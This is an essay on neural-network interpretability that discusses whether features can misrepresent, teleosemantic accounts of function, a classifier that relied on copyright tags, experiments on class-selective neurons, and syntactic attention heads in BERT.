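Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the label, and credit it to Jerry Fodor. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use it against the claim that large models converge on similar representations because they are all approximating one underlying reality. The evidence for convergence is that when one model treats two inputs as similar, other models tend to do so too. But two models that both treat dark cows as similar to horses would score as similar whether they shared a concept of horses and a mistake about cows, or a broader concept and no mistake.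 Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation, and that much of the reported convergence disappeared when they corrected for this.

John's worry is more practical. A feature that fires on horses and dark cows looks polysemantic, like the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher might then train another sparse autoencoder to split it into cleaner parts, but there may be none if the feature has one meaning and is sometimes wrong.

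The teleosemantic solution is to ask what training optimised the feature to do. The feature can then have the function of firing when horses are present and fail to perform it, as a stopped heart fails to pump blood. On this view, John says, interpretability researchers must find out "what an activation vector has been optimized for, not just what it does". He doesn't endorse the view, which he calls arguably the most popular account of function in philosophy but not necessarily the right way to tackle the problem. He sees merit in it because it deals with misrepresentation, which correlational methods don't.

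Several readers doubted that a feature's selection history makes firing on a cow at night a malfunction. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* pointed out that past selection may never have counted against it. If the training images included no cows at night, no weight update ever depended on how the feature responded to one. A defender could reply that the feature is for horses because it was reinforced by horses and not by cows. But the new cow resembles the training horses in whatever way makes the feature fire, and so does any new horse. The commenter suggested calling the firing a malfunction if future selection will act against it, but that doesn't help with a network whose weights stay frozen.

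Another reader questioned whether training pushes individual components to have tidy meanings. A network could recognise objects perfectly with detectors for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Training would then set a standard for the network as a whole, but perhaps not for each component.

The sparse autoencoder may also have measured the network badly, so its horse feature fires on the cow although the network's own horse detector doesn't. Or the network may have an error-prone horse detector that later circuitry corrects. Neither explanation depends on what the feature means, and researchers would have to rule out both before calling the firing a mistake by the network.

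### Testing for mistakes without history

One commenter proposed a test for mistakes that doesn't involve selection. Firing on the cow is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what someone would see on pointing a flashlight at the animal. A confident prediction of "horse" is wrong if the light shows a cow. But if the prediction is evenly split between brown fur and black-and-white spots, the feature may just mean "horse or cow at night".

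A common penalty for a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Suppose that one version of a network, shown a horse-like shape in the dark, gives a probability of 0.95 to a horse and 0.05 to a cow, while another version gives 0.5 to each.

| Prediction | Cost if it is a horse | Cost if it is a cow | Average if half the shapes are cows | Average if 1 in 20 is a cow |
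|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 0.95, cow 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.52 | 0.20 |
| Horse 0.5, cow 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The confident network is badly wrong whenever the shape is a cow. But if only one in twenty of these shapes is a cow, it does much better on average, and training on such pictures would reinforce the same response that causes the error on this cow. So a feature can make a mistake without being defective, and a response can be wrong even if the record shows that training favoured it.

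In the image-cleaning network, a researcher could test the reply without a checkpoint, starting by comparing the output with a clear photograph of the same scene. If the output has a mane that the photograph lacks, the researcher can replace the horse feature's activity with its activity on a picture of a cow in daylight. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention. If it removes the mane and brings the output closer to the photograph, the feature was making the output less accurate.

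Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a more systematic version of the idea. Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford, wanted a notion of representation that researchers could test in language models. She divides a model in two. The upstream part turns an input s into a set of activations h(s), and the downstream part turns those activations into an output. The model is performing some task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She proposes that the activations represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

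- Information: the pattern of activations across the task's inputs carries information about Z.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding illustrates the last criterion with a hypothetical error by a version of the language model BERT tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. On Harding's account, the activations misrepresent the word if they lead the downstream part of the model to process it as a verb when it is a noun. This usually makes the model do worse at its task, though not always. Similarly, the horse feature misrepresents the cow if it makes the later layers process the picture as they process pictures of horses.

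Harding doesn't offer the criteria as a strict definition, and others have dropped the one about misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purpose of identifying beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so the test for whether something is a representation needn't include the possibility of error. It also objects to making representation relative to a task, at least in a general theory. However, the criteria of information and use don't settle what the horse feature represents. It carries information about both horses and horses-or-dark-cows, and the later layers might be using either. To choose between these labels, a researcher needs to know which outputs count as errors.

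The commenter's reply and Harding's criteria don't require knowing how the feature formed, but both still need a standard of correctness. If a researcher says that activity in a middle layer is a prediction of brown fur, the disjunction problem returns, because it might be a prediction of "brown fur, or spotted fur in the dark". The problem stops only at the output, where the researcher can compare a picture with a photograph, or a guessed word with the word that came next.

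Someone still has to decide that this is the right comparison, and the model's history may inform that decision. Harding draws on Nicholas Shea's theory, in which a system's task functions are robust behaviours that selection or learning has stabilised. She says tasks are easier to specify for artificial models than for animals because engineers train the models on an explicit objective. But the history doesn't always identify a single task, since engineers often pre-train a model on one objective and tune it on another.

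Researchers can use standards other than the training objective. For example, they could score a network whose weights someone set by hand on how well it classifies photographs, then look for features that cause errors. Petersen would probably object that the researchers supplied this standard themselves. He says that an image classifier that labels a raccoon a cat is likewise wrong only because we want it to pick out cats. A theory of the mind can't use a standard supplied this way, but interpretability researchers can, provided they state the task. If they take the standard from training instead, they need only the objective and not the history of the horse feature.

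### What selection leaves open

Even the feature's full history might not determine what to call it, just as training couldn't distinguish red from octagonal if the two always occurred together. The usual example in philosophy is the frog, which can't tell a fly from a pellet. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, points out that a simple teleosemantic theory allows the frog's signal to mean "there is a fly", "there is a small dark moving thing" or "there is food".

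Defenders of teleosemantics often reply with a distinction that Sober drew in 1984. His example is a toy with holes of decreasing size between its levels. Its small balls are all red, its medium ones blue and its large ones yellow. After a shake, only the small red balls are at the bottom. The toy has selected balls that are both red and small, but it has selected them *for* being small. Small blue balls would also have reached the bottom, and large red ones wouldn't have.

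In the frog's case, the argument is that evolution selected the snapping mechanism for detecting flies, and responding to small, dark, moving things was just the means. If those things had been pellets, the mechanism wouldn't have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism that responded to red triangles.

Goode and Griffiths objected that this argument extends beyond flies. If flies hadn't helped frogs survive and reproduce, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did, so by the same reasoning the frog represents "a fitness-enhancing thing". Every other creature's representations would then have the same content. The equivalent claim for networks would be that all features represent whatever lowers the loss.

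Goode and Griffiths thought the mistake was to compare properties at different levels of explanation, like asking whether a toy selected balls for being red or for being coloured. Artiga rejects this diagnosis because a fly doesn't have to be nutritious in the way that a red ball has to be coloured, so it makes sense to ask what would have happened if flies weren't nutritious.

His own criticism is that Sober's test separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, and the frog's case has no such properties. The colour of the balls had no effect, whereas changing either property of the flies would change what evolves. If flies hadn't been dark and moving, frogs wouldn't have caught them, and if flies hadn't been food, catching them wouldn't have helped. The test also makes the content of a frog's brain state depend on irrelevant facts. If flies had lacked the protein that frogs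 need, whether frogs evolved to hunt some other animal would depend on whether the other animals with that protein were poisonous or too fast to catch. It is hard to believe that this determines what a frog represents when it sees a fly.

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* divides the problem in two. Horizontal indeterminacy concerns different points along the causal path, such as the insect and the pattern of light it casts on the eye. Millikan's version of teleosemantics can deal with this by asking what the part of the animal that uses the signal needed to succeed. A dragonfly's motor system needed a mosquito to be there, not a pattern of light. Vertical indeterminacy concerns different properties of the same thing. The mosquito was a small, nutritious, non-poisonous insect, and all of these properties helped the dragonfly, so asking what the motor system needed doesn't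 pick out one of them.

The horse feature's function is ambiguous in two ways. The feature could signal the horse itself or the arrangement of pixels it produces in a photograph, which are different points on the same causal path. It could also signal that the animal in the picture is a horse, that it is a hoofed animal, or that it is something annotators call a horse. Training on photographs might have reinforced the feature equally for signalling any of these.

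Researchers can retrain the network with one property removed from the data. If the same feature still forms, they can rule out that property, as with the colour of Sober's balls. The method works less well when the property did contribute, because a different feature may then form, and which one forms depends on what else is in the data.

### The classifier that looked for copyright tags

Training can reinforce something far from what the task's name suggests, as it did in one real image classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models that label photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers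 and weighs them with a linear formula. Only the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag.

The models' test scores gave no hint of this. The classifier was well behind the network across all 20 categories, with an average precision of 59.99% against 72.12%, but on horses it scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%. To see what the scores rested on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the model's output f(x) and assigns each pixel p a share R_p of the credit, so that the shares add up to the output:

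Σ_p R_p = f(x)

In the heatmaps, the shares for the network fell on the horse and rider, while those for the classifier were concentrated in the lower left corner, where some of the photographs had a tag naming their source.

The team then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse. The classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse.

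About a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's organisers had collected the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, and that nobody noticed the tags for many years. The tags were in both the training and test images, so relying on them improved the classifier's score.

The classifier also relied on clues other than the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered its heatmaps and found four strategies for horses: a horse with a rider, the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. "Tag detector" is therefore too narrow a label for the classifier's horse output, although the output did depend on the tag in many of the photographs.

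The designers set the task of recognizing horses, but training also reinforced a response to the tag. A historical label based on the task would have misled anyone predicting how the classifier would label a new photograph. A label based on the reinforced response would have been much better, but Lapuschkin and colleagues found that response by examining and editing inputs to the finished classifier. They looked for tags in the dataset because a heatmap had highlighted one, and the tags they found there explained where the response came from.

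This case raises the same problem as the frog, with the tag corresponding to the small dark thing and the horse to the fly. Training favoured the response to tags because tags were easy to detect and because they went with horses, and the response wouldn't have formed if either had been false. Someone who follows Millikan could say that the response represents a horse, since a horse had to be there for the answer to be right. On Neander's view, it represents a tag, since its function is to respond to tags. The two views disagree about the sports car, which did have a tag. The classifier made a mistake if the response represents a horse, but was correct if it represents a tag. The training record was supposed to determine what counts as an error, but in this case it supports both verdicts.

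Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network avoided the tag because it was trained differently. It was first trained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection with categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel", so it already had filters that responded to the look of the animals. The classifier had learned from the small benchmark alone. It also processed regions of each image separately, so it could easily put weight on a single corner. The explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in design as well as training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

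The network also learned a shortcut, using plain blue strips at the edges of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so for the last stage of training its designers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges, which usually produced such strips around aeroplanes. Inspecting heatmaps by hand hadn't revealed the shortcut, but sorting them into clusters did, and changing the padding method had a strong effect on the network's answers. Knowing how the designers had prepared the images makes it possible to identify the strips as padding and suggests what to change in a test.

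### What a word embedding is about

Even when selection history determines a definite function, it may not be the one researchers expect. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's kind of teleosemantics to an algorithm that produces word embeddings, the lists of numbers language models use to represent words. A talk abstract from Umeå University describes a similar project for Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, and notes that its embeddings appear to track aspects of what words mean.

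In one version of Word2Vec, the network learns to predict which words occur near a given word. It has an embedding v_w for each word w and a second list of numbers u_c for each word c that might occur nearby, and it calculates

P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts both lists to make the words that really do occur nearby more probable. An embedding is therefore useful to the rest of the algorithm only so far as it helps to predict a word's neighbours.

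Mallory concludes that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. On this analysis, the embedding of "horse" describes the word's tendency to occur near words like "saddle" and "gallop", not the animal. It would be inaccurate if the word didn't occur near them, whatever horses were like. Petersen similarly remarks in the dialogue that a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next word well, so it hasn't made a mistake by the standard of next-word prediction.

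Mallory also argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe something and direct what happens next, as the frog's signal does when it triggers a snap. They also represent things somewhat as maps do, because moving from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in the contexts they describe.

Researchers more often name directions within embeddings, such as "gender" or "animal". Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so the analysis of whole embeddings doesn't show that these names are wrong. But a researcher who wants to justify the name "animal" by what training selected for would have to show that the direction helped the algorithm by signalling animals, not just by signalling that a word occurs near "fur", "feed" and "wild".

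## Neurons that respond to one image class

Some neurons in image classifiers fire far more for one class, such as cats, than for any other. Researchers have ablated these neurons partway through training and have also kept them from forming.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this preference, called class selectivity, with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged a neuron's activity over the test images of each class, then compared the highest class average, μ_max, with the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

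SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Suppose a neuron's activity averages 3.0 on cats and 0.5 on everything else. Its index is 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. If it averaged 2.0 on everything else, the index would be 1.0/5.0, or 0.2. The index is 0 for a neuron that is equally active on every class and 1 for a neuron that is active on only one.

A high selectivity score doesn't make a neuron a good detector. A neuron that fired on only ten of a thousand cat photographs, and on nothing else, would score 1 while missing 99% of the cats. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that the network's most selective neurons missed many images of their class, fired on many images of other classes, or both.

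If a network trained to recognise cats contains a neuron that prefers cats, that does not by itself show that training produced the neuron because it helped the network recognise cats.

### Removing selective neurons from a finished network

If networks depend on their selective neurons, ablating those neurons should impair them more than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and the 50-layer ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They zeroed the activity of one neuron at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

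In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. The early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and the later ones showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing selective neurons was no more damaging than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, but they cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves.

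In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues also found that deleting a selective neuron slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective ones reduced it. But their networks performed best with both kinds of neuron, so they didn't conclude that selective neurons are useless.

Removing one neuron can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on one class while barely changing its average accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately, using AlexNet and ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One neuron in the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23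 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points on one class lowers the average by 50/365, or 0.14 points.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but found that more selective neurons tend to do more damage to the class they affect most, so the two studies are compatible. When they used a neuron's selectivity for each of the 365 classes to predict its most affected class, they were right 38% of the time. That is far better than chance, but naming neurons this way would usually give the wrong class. The bed neuron illustrates the difficulty, since the class it affected most was youth hostels, but "bed" is clearly the better label.

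Small groups of neurons can matter even more to a class. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removing the 20 most important of 512 neurons in one layer cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The researchers chose the neurons by how much removing them reduced accuracy on ski resorts, which shows what a class depends on more directly than looking for selective neurons does.

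### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective neurons. The rest of the network learned to work with the neuron present, so it may fail when the neuron is removed, even if training could have found a solution without selective neurons. Ablation can also understate a neuron's role, because removing one of several neurons that do the same job may have no effect.

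Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened in training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective because its job is to name a class. The penalty had these effects:

| Network and images | Mean selectivity, no penalty | Mean selectivity, with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
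|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.03 | down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. ResNet18 fell to about 25% under a strong reward.

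A network trained with a penalty on selective neurons could still spread its preference for cats over many neurons, none of which is selective alone. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved from single neurons to combinations. However, the combinations were always more selective than single neurons, and the penalty hardly affected them in the last two layers before the output. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that networks don't need cat neurons than that they don't need cat features.

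Whether lower selectivity helps also depends on the test. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the penalty on images with natural-looking corruptions, and ResNet18's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17%. But the less selective networks were easier to fool with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors.

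### Selectivity in the first epoch

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why training produces so many selective neurons if networks can do without them. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured selectivity after each one. Leavitt and Morcos are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

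Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's main groups of layers. It then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three groups, but stayed high in the last group, next to the output.

The team then ablated neurons at successive checkpoints, starting with the most selective. This did more damage early in training than later in the first and third groups of layers, but the trend was less clear in the second. At every checkpoint, removing neurons from these groups in random order did more damage than removing the most selective first. Even when they were most useful, the selective neurons in these groups seem to have mattered less than the average neuron.

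Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the first three groups, with α = −20. When the penalty applied from the start of training, the network learned much less well and hadn't recovered after 60 epochs. When it began after one to five epochs, accuracy was almost normal. They conclude that the network needs selective neurons early in training, especially in the first epoch, and that these neurons remain afterwards as a vestige.

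I think "necessary" is too strong. Penalising selectivity from the start made little difference at α = −1, the setting that had helped ResNet18 most. A network penalised at α = −20 for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20. Losing early selectivity may therefore delay learning without preventing it, although selective neurons might also have formed late, once the penalty was gone.

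The strong penalty may have done harm in other ways, too. A network that spreads its guesses evenly over 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln(1,000), or about 6.9. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3, roughly where these layers normally settle, adds 6 to the loss. The penalty would then influence gradient descent about as much as the classification loss does, while the weights are still close to random. The same penalty did little harm one epoch later, so timing matters, but any disruption may affect a network more in its first epoch. Penalising some irrelevant property equally hard from the start would help to separate these explanations.

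### Whether selective neurons are vestigial

The selective neurons in ResNet-50's earlier layers partly qualify as vestigial, since removing them reduces accuracy less as training goes on. Removing them still does some damage, though, and Ranadive and colleagues report the effect on overall accuracy, which can miss a large loss on one class. Their curves also average over whole groups of layers, so they don't show that a neuron that responds most strongly to cats at epoch 90 already did so in epoch 1, which must be true if it is a leftover from that time. The description doesn't fit the selective neurons in the last group of layers, which matter more than other neurons throughout training.

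In a September 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra used selective neurons as an example of how studying only finished models can mislead. She said that if you prevent a model from developing these neurons, "its performance actually improves", and that they might be vestigial and might even be holding the model back. She had already listed them among possible leftovers of training in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), where she also granted that causal claims require interventions.

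Her summary fits ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, but the best result there came from reducing selectivity by about a third rather than preventing it. Reducing it much further lowered accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks didn't improve, and in ResNet-50, strong suppression from the first epoch did harm for as long as it continued. A safer summary is that networks often develop more selectivity than they need. Her suggestion that the neurons may be vestigial is in some tension with the claim that preventing them helps, because a vestigial component must once have been useful.

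The disagreement is easier to sort out if we separate three questions, because a positive answer to each supports a different kind of label:

| Question | Suitable experiment | What a "yes" supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does this trained network use the neuron? | Ablate it and check every class | A causal-role label, such as "helps to recognise bedrooms" |
| Does training need such neurons? | Penalise selectivity throughout training | A claim about learning the task, but no label for a particular neuron |
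| Did such neurons help along the way? | Ablate them at early checkpoints, or penalise selectivity only in certain epochs | A historical label, such as "helped in the first epoch" |

The answer to the first question is yes for the bed neuron, whatever the answers to the others. The answer to the second is mostly no for the networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained, so a network that has a cat neuron doesn't necessarily need it. The answer to the third is a qualified yes for ResNet-50.

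That still doesn't establish a selected-effect function, which requires that training strengthened the neurons because they signalled their classes. Ranadive and colleagues speculate about why it might have. Early in training, the activity of early and late layers is very similar, which suggests that the network is behaving almost like a linear formula. An early neuron that prefers cats could then pass its signal almost directly to the output through the connections that skip over layers, as a crude shortcut. If they are right, "cat detector" describes what training once reinforced, but it is a bad guide to which neurons the finished network relies on, as ablation had already shown in 2018. The training record helped to explain why the neurons were there.

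### Later findings

More recent work has mostly supported looking at single classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off 26 neurons that responded specifically to classical music and jazz in an audio model. This changed how well the model classified genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) chose channels in an image network by how much they contributed to the output. Removing 2% of them greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Choosing channels by contribution was also more reliable than choosing them by activity, which the selectivity index measures.

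Model size may also matter. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) found that as vision and language models grow, the neurons that different models have in common become more selective and the rest become less so. An average over all neurons, like the one Leavitt and Morcos penalised, would not separate these opposite trends.

*IRIS* (2026) tracked another kind of selectivity through training: how selectively the units of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, respond to edges at particular angles. The early layers developed this selectivity very early in training and kept it, while the deep layers gradually lost theirs. Class selectivity in ResNet-50 also fell during training, but in the early layers. Such a decline doesn't show whether the lost selectivity was ever useful.

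## Attention heads that follow syntax in BERT

Saphra's doubts about finished models apply to attention heads that seem to follow the grammar of a sentence, as well as to selective neurons. In The Gradient, she asked whether language models really use these heads. Researchers have since suppressed and promoted this syntactic structure during training.

An attention head is a component of a transformer that passes information from one word to another. For each word i, it calculates a weight α_ij for every word j in the text, then mixes information from all the words in those proportions:

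α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The head computes the lists of numbers q, k and v from its input, using parameters learned in training. The attention weights α_ij for each word i add up to 1, and o_i is the head's output for that word. In "The bird builds ugly nests", a head might give "builds" an attention weight of 0.9 when computing its output for "nests". That output would then consist mostly of information about "builds", and researchers would say that "nests" attends to "builds".

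BERT learned mainly by predicting hidden words in English text from the words on both sides. Its training data had no labels for subjects, verbs or objects. The standard version has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

### Heads that link verbs to their objects

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used each attention head to predict a word's parent, meaning the word it grammatically depends on. In "ugly nests", for example, the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of a subject or an object is its verb. The head's prediction was whichever other word the given word attended to most. The team checked these predictions against newspaper sentences annotated with the correct parents.

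One head in the eighth layer linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. The best fixed rule, which always chose the word two places to the left, reached 40.0%. For subjects, the best head reached 58.5%, against 45.5% for always choosing the next word. When the direct-object head had no object to link, as with words other than nouns, it mostly attended to a marker that separates passages. Changing the attention to that marker made little difference to BERT's output.

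Heads specialise, so no single head does well on a whole sentence. Researchers measure overall performance with a parse score called the unlabelled attachment score (UAS). It is "unlabelled" because it counts whether the parent is right and ignores the type of relation:

UAS = words matched to the correct parent / words that have a parent

In "The bird builds ugly nests", every word except the main verb, "builds", has a parent. If the heads find three of these four parents, the score is 75%. The best single head in BERT scored 34.5%, not far above the 26.3% for a rule that always chose the word to the right. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine all the heads with information about the words, and it scored 77%. A similar classifier that had the words and the distances between them, but no attention weights, scored 58%.

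This is good evidence of what the heads respond to. Clark and colleagues call BERT's grasp of syntax a by-product of its training, but they mean only that nobody trained it on grammar. They leave open whether syntactic attention helped to lower the loss. They also consider it important that a head has learned a grammatical relation, even if BERT doesn't always use that head when making predictions.

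### Which heads survive pruning

The evidence that models use such heads came from translation models, not BERT. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied the encoder, the part of a translation model that processes the sentence to be translated. Some of its 48 heads attended to a neighbouring word, some followed grammatical relations, and one in the first layer attended to rare words.

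To find out which heads mattered, the team multiplied each head's output by a gate g_i and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ · Σ_i P(g_i ≠ 0)

Raising λ closed more gates. In English-to-Russian translation, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads that attended to neighbouring tokens or followed grammatical relations were removed last.

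The order of pruning suggests that these heads are useful, but unlike in a simple ablation, the encoder kept learning while heads were removed, and some heads took over functions from others. For instance, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows which functions a translation model keeps when it has fewer heads, and these may differ from the ones it relied on before pruning.

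Voita and colleagues also found a hint that a model needs more heads to learn translation than to perform it. They pruned a model from 144 heads in total to 26, and it scored 28.90 BLEU. A model trained from the start with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. The pruned model's extra training may account for some of the gap.

### By-products and entangled leftovers

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg* compares these findings with an old mistake about birds. The tawny-flanked prinia lays eggs with markings unique to each bird, and European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage. Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. The evidence now favours him. When nesting birds with such eggs spread to islands without parasites, for example, their descendants gradually lost the markings.

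Saphra thinks interpretability researchers can make similar mistakes. The heads that Clark and colleagues observed might be by-products that the model doesn't need. Ablation can also mislead if the heads are vestigial, meaning that they were useful early in training but the model then developed a better method. Other components might have adapted to their presence, so removing them could harm the model even though it no longer benefits from them.

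A head that adds 3 to some quantity inside the network, while a later component subtracts 3, would have this effect:

| Components present | Net effect |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Only the later component | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing the head alone disturbs the network, but removing it along with the component that cancels it doesn't. Ablation can therefore expose this kind of leftover without an early checkpoint, if researchers can find that component. This may be very hard when the cancelling is spread over hundreds of components, though an early checkpoint could then suggest where to look.

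Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Saphra points out that a model may have needed a component in order to learn, even if the component looks unimportant in the finished model, just as an animal might evolve webbing for gliding before it evolves wings.

She doesn't think every claim needs a training record. In The Gradient, she grants that causal claims need interventions, and she accepts that a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property or that a layer still contains some information. By her standard, then, the label "direct-object head" is safe as a description of what the head responds to. The claim that such heads give BERT its command of grammar needs more evidence.

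### A jump in the parse score

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and two colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They first looked at MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points. They calculated a parse score for each model, using the most accurate head for each grammatical relation. They chose those heads using the annotations, so the score measures how well the best heads match the grammar, not whether the model uses them.

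To measure grammatical ability separately, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the other, so guessing scores 50%.

Models with higher parse scores weren't significantly better at grammar or at predicting hidden words. This is some evidence against a strong link, but Saphra suggests the 25 models may have been too similar in their syntactic attention for a difference to show.

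The team then trained BERT again from three random starting points. In every run, the parse score jumped about 20,000 steps into training and then levelled off. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the grammar score began to jump just after the parse score did. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous measures, so they weren't caused by a scoring threshold.

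The order fits the idea that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but something else that developed at the same time could have produced both.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test the link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

The sum runs over all pairs of words that a grammar program had linked, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added up over both directions. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it. The results are averages over three runs for each setting:

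| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar score, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar score, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppression throughout training prevented the jump in the parse score, and grammatical ability didn't jump either. The results suggest that suppression was particularly bad for grammar, rather than just slowing all learning. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models predicted words about as well as the ordinary ones had after 100,000, but their grammar score was 12 points lower. The comparison is rough, because the standard error of the score at 300,000 steps is 5 points.

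Promoting syntactic attention made both jumps happen earlier. It also made the models much worse at predicting words in the long run, so more syntactic attention is not always better for BERT.

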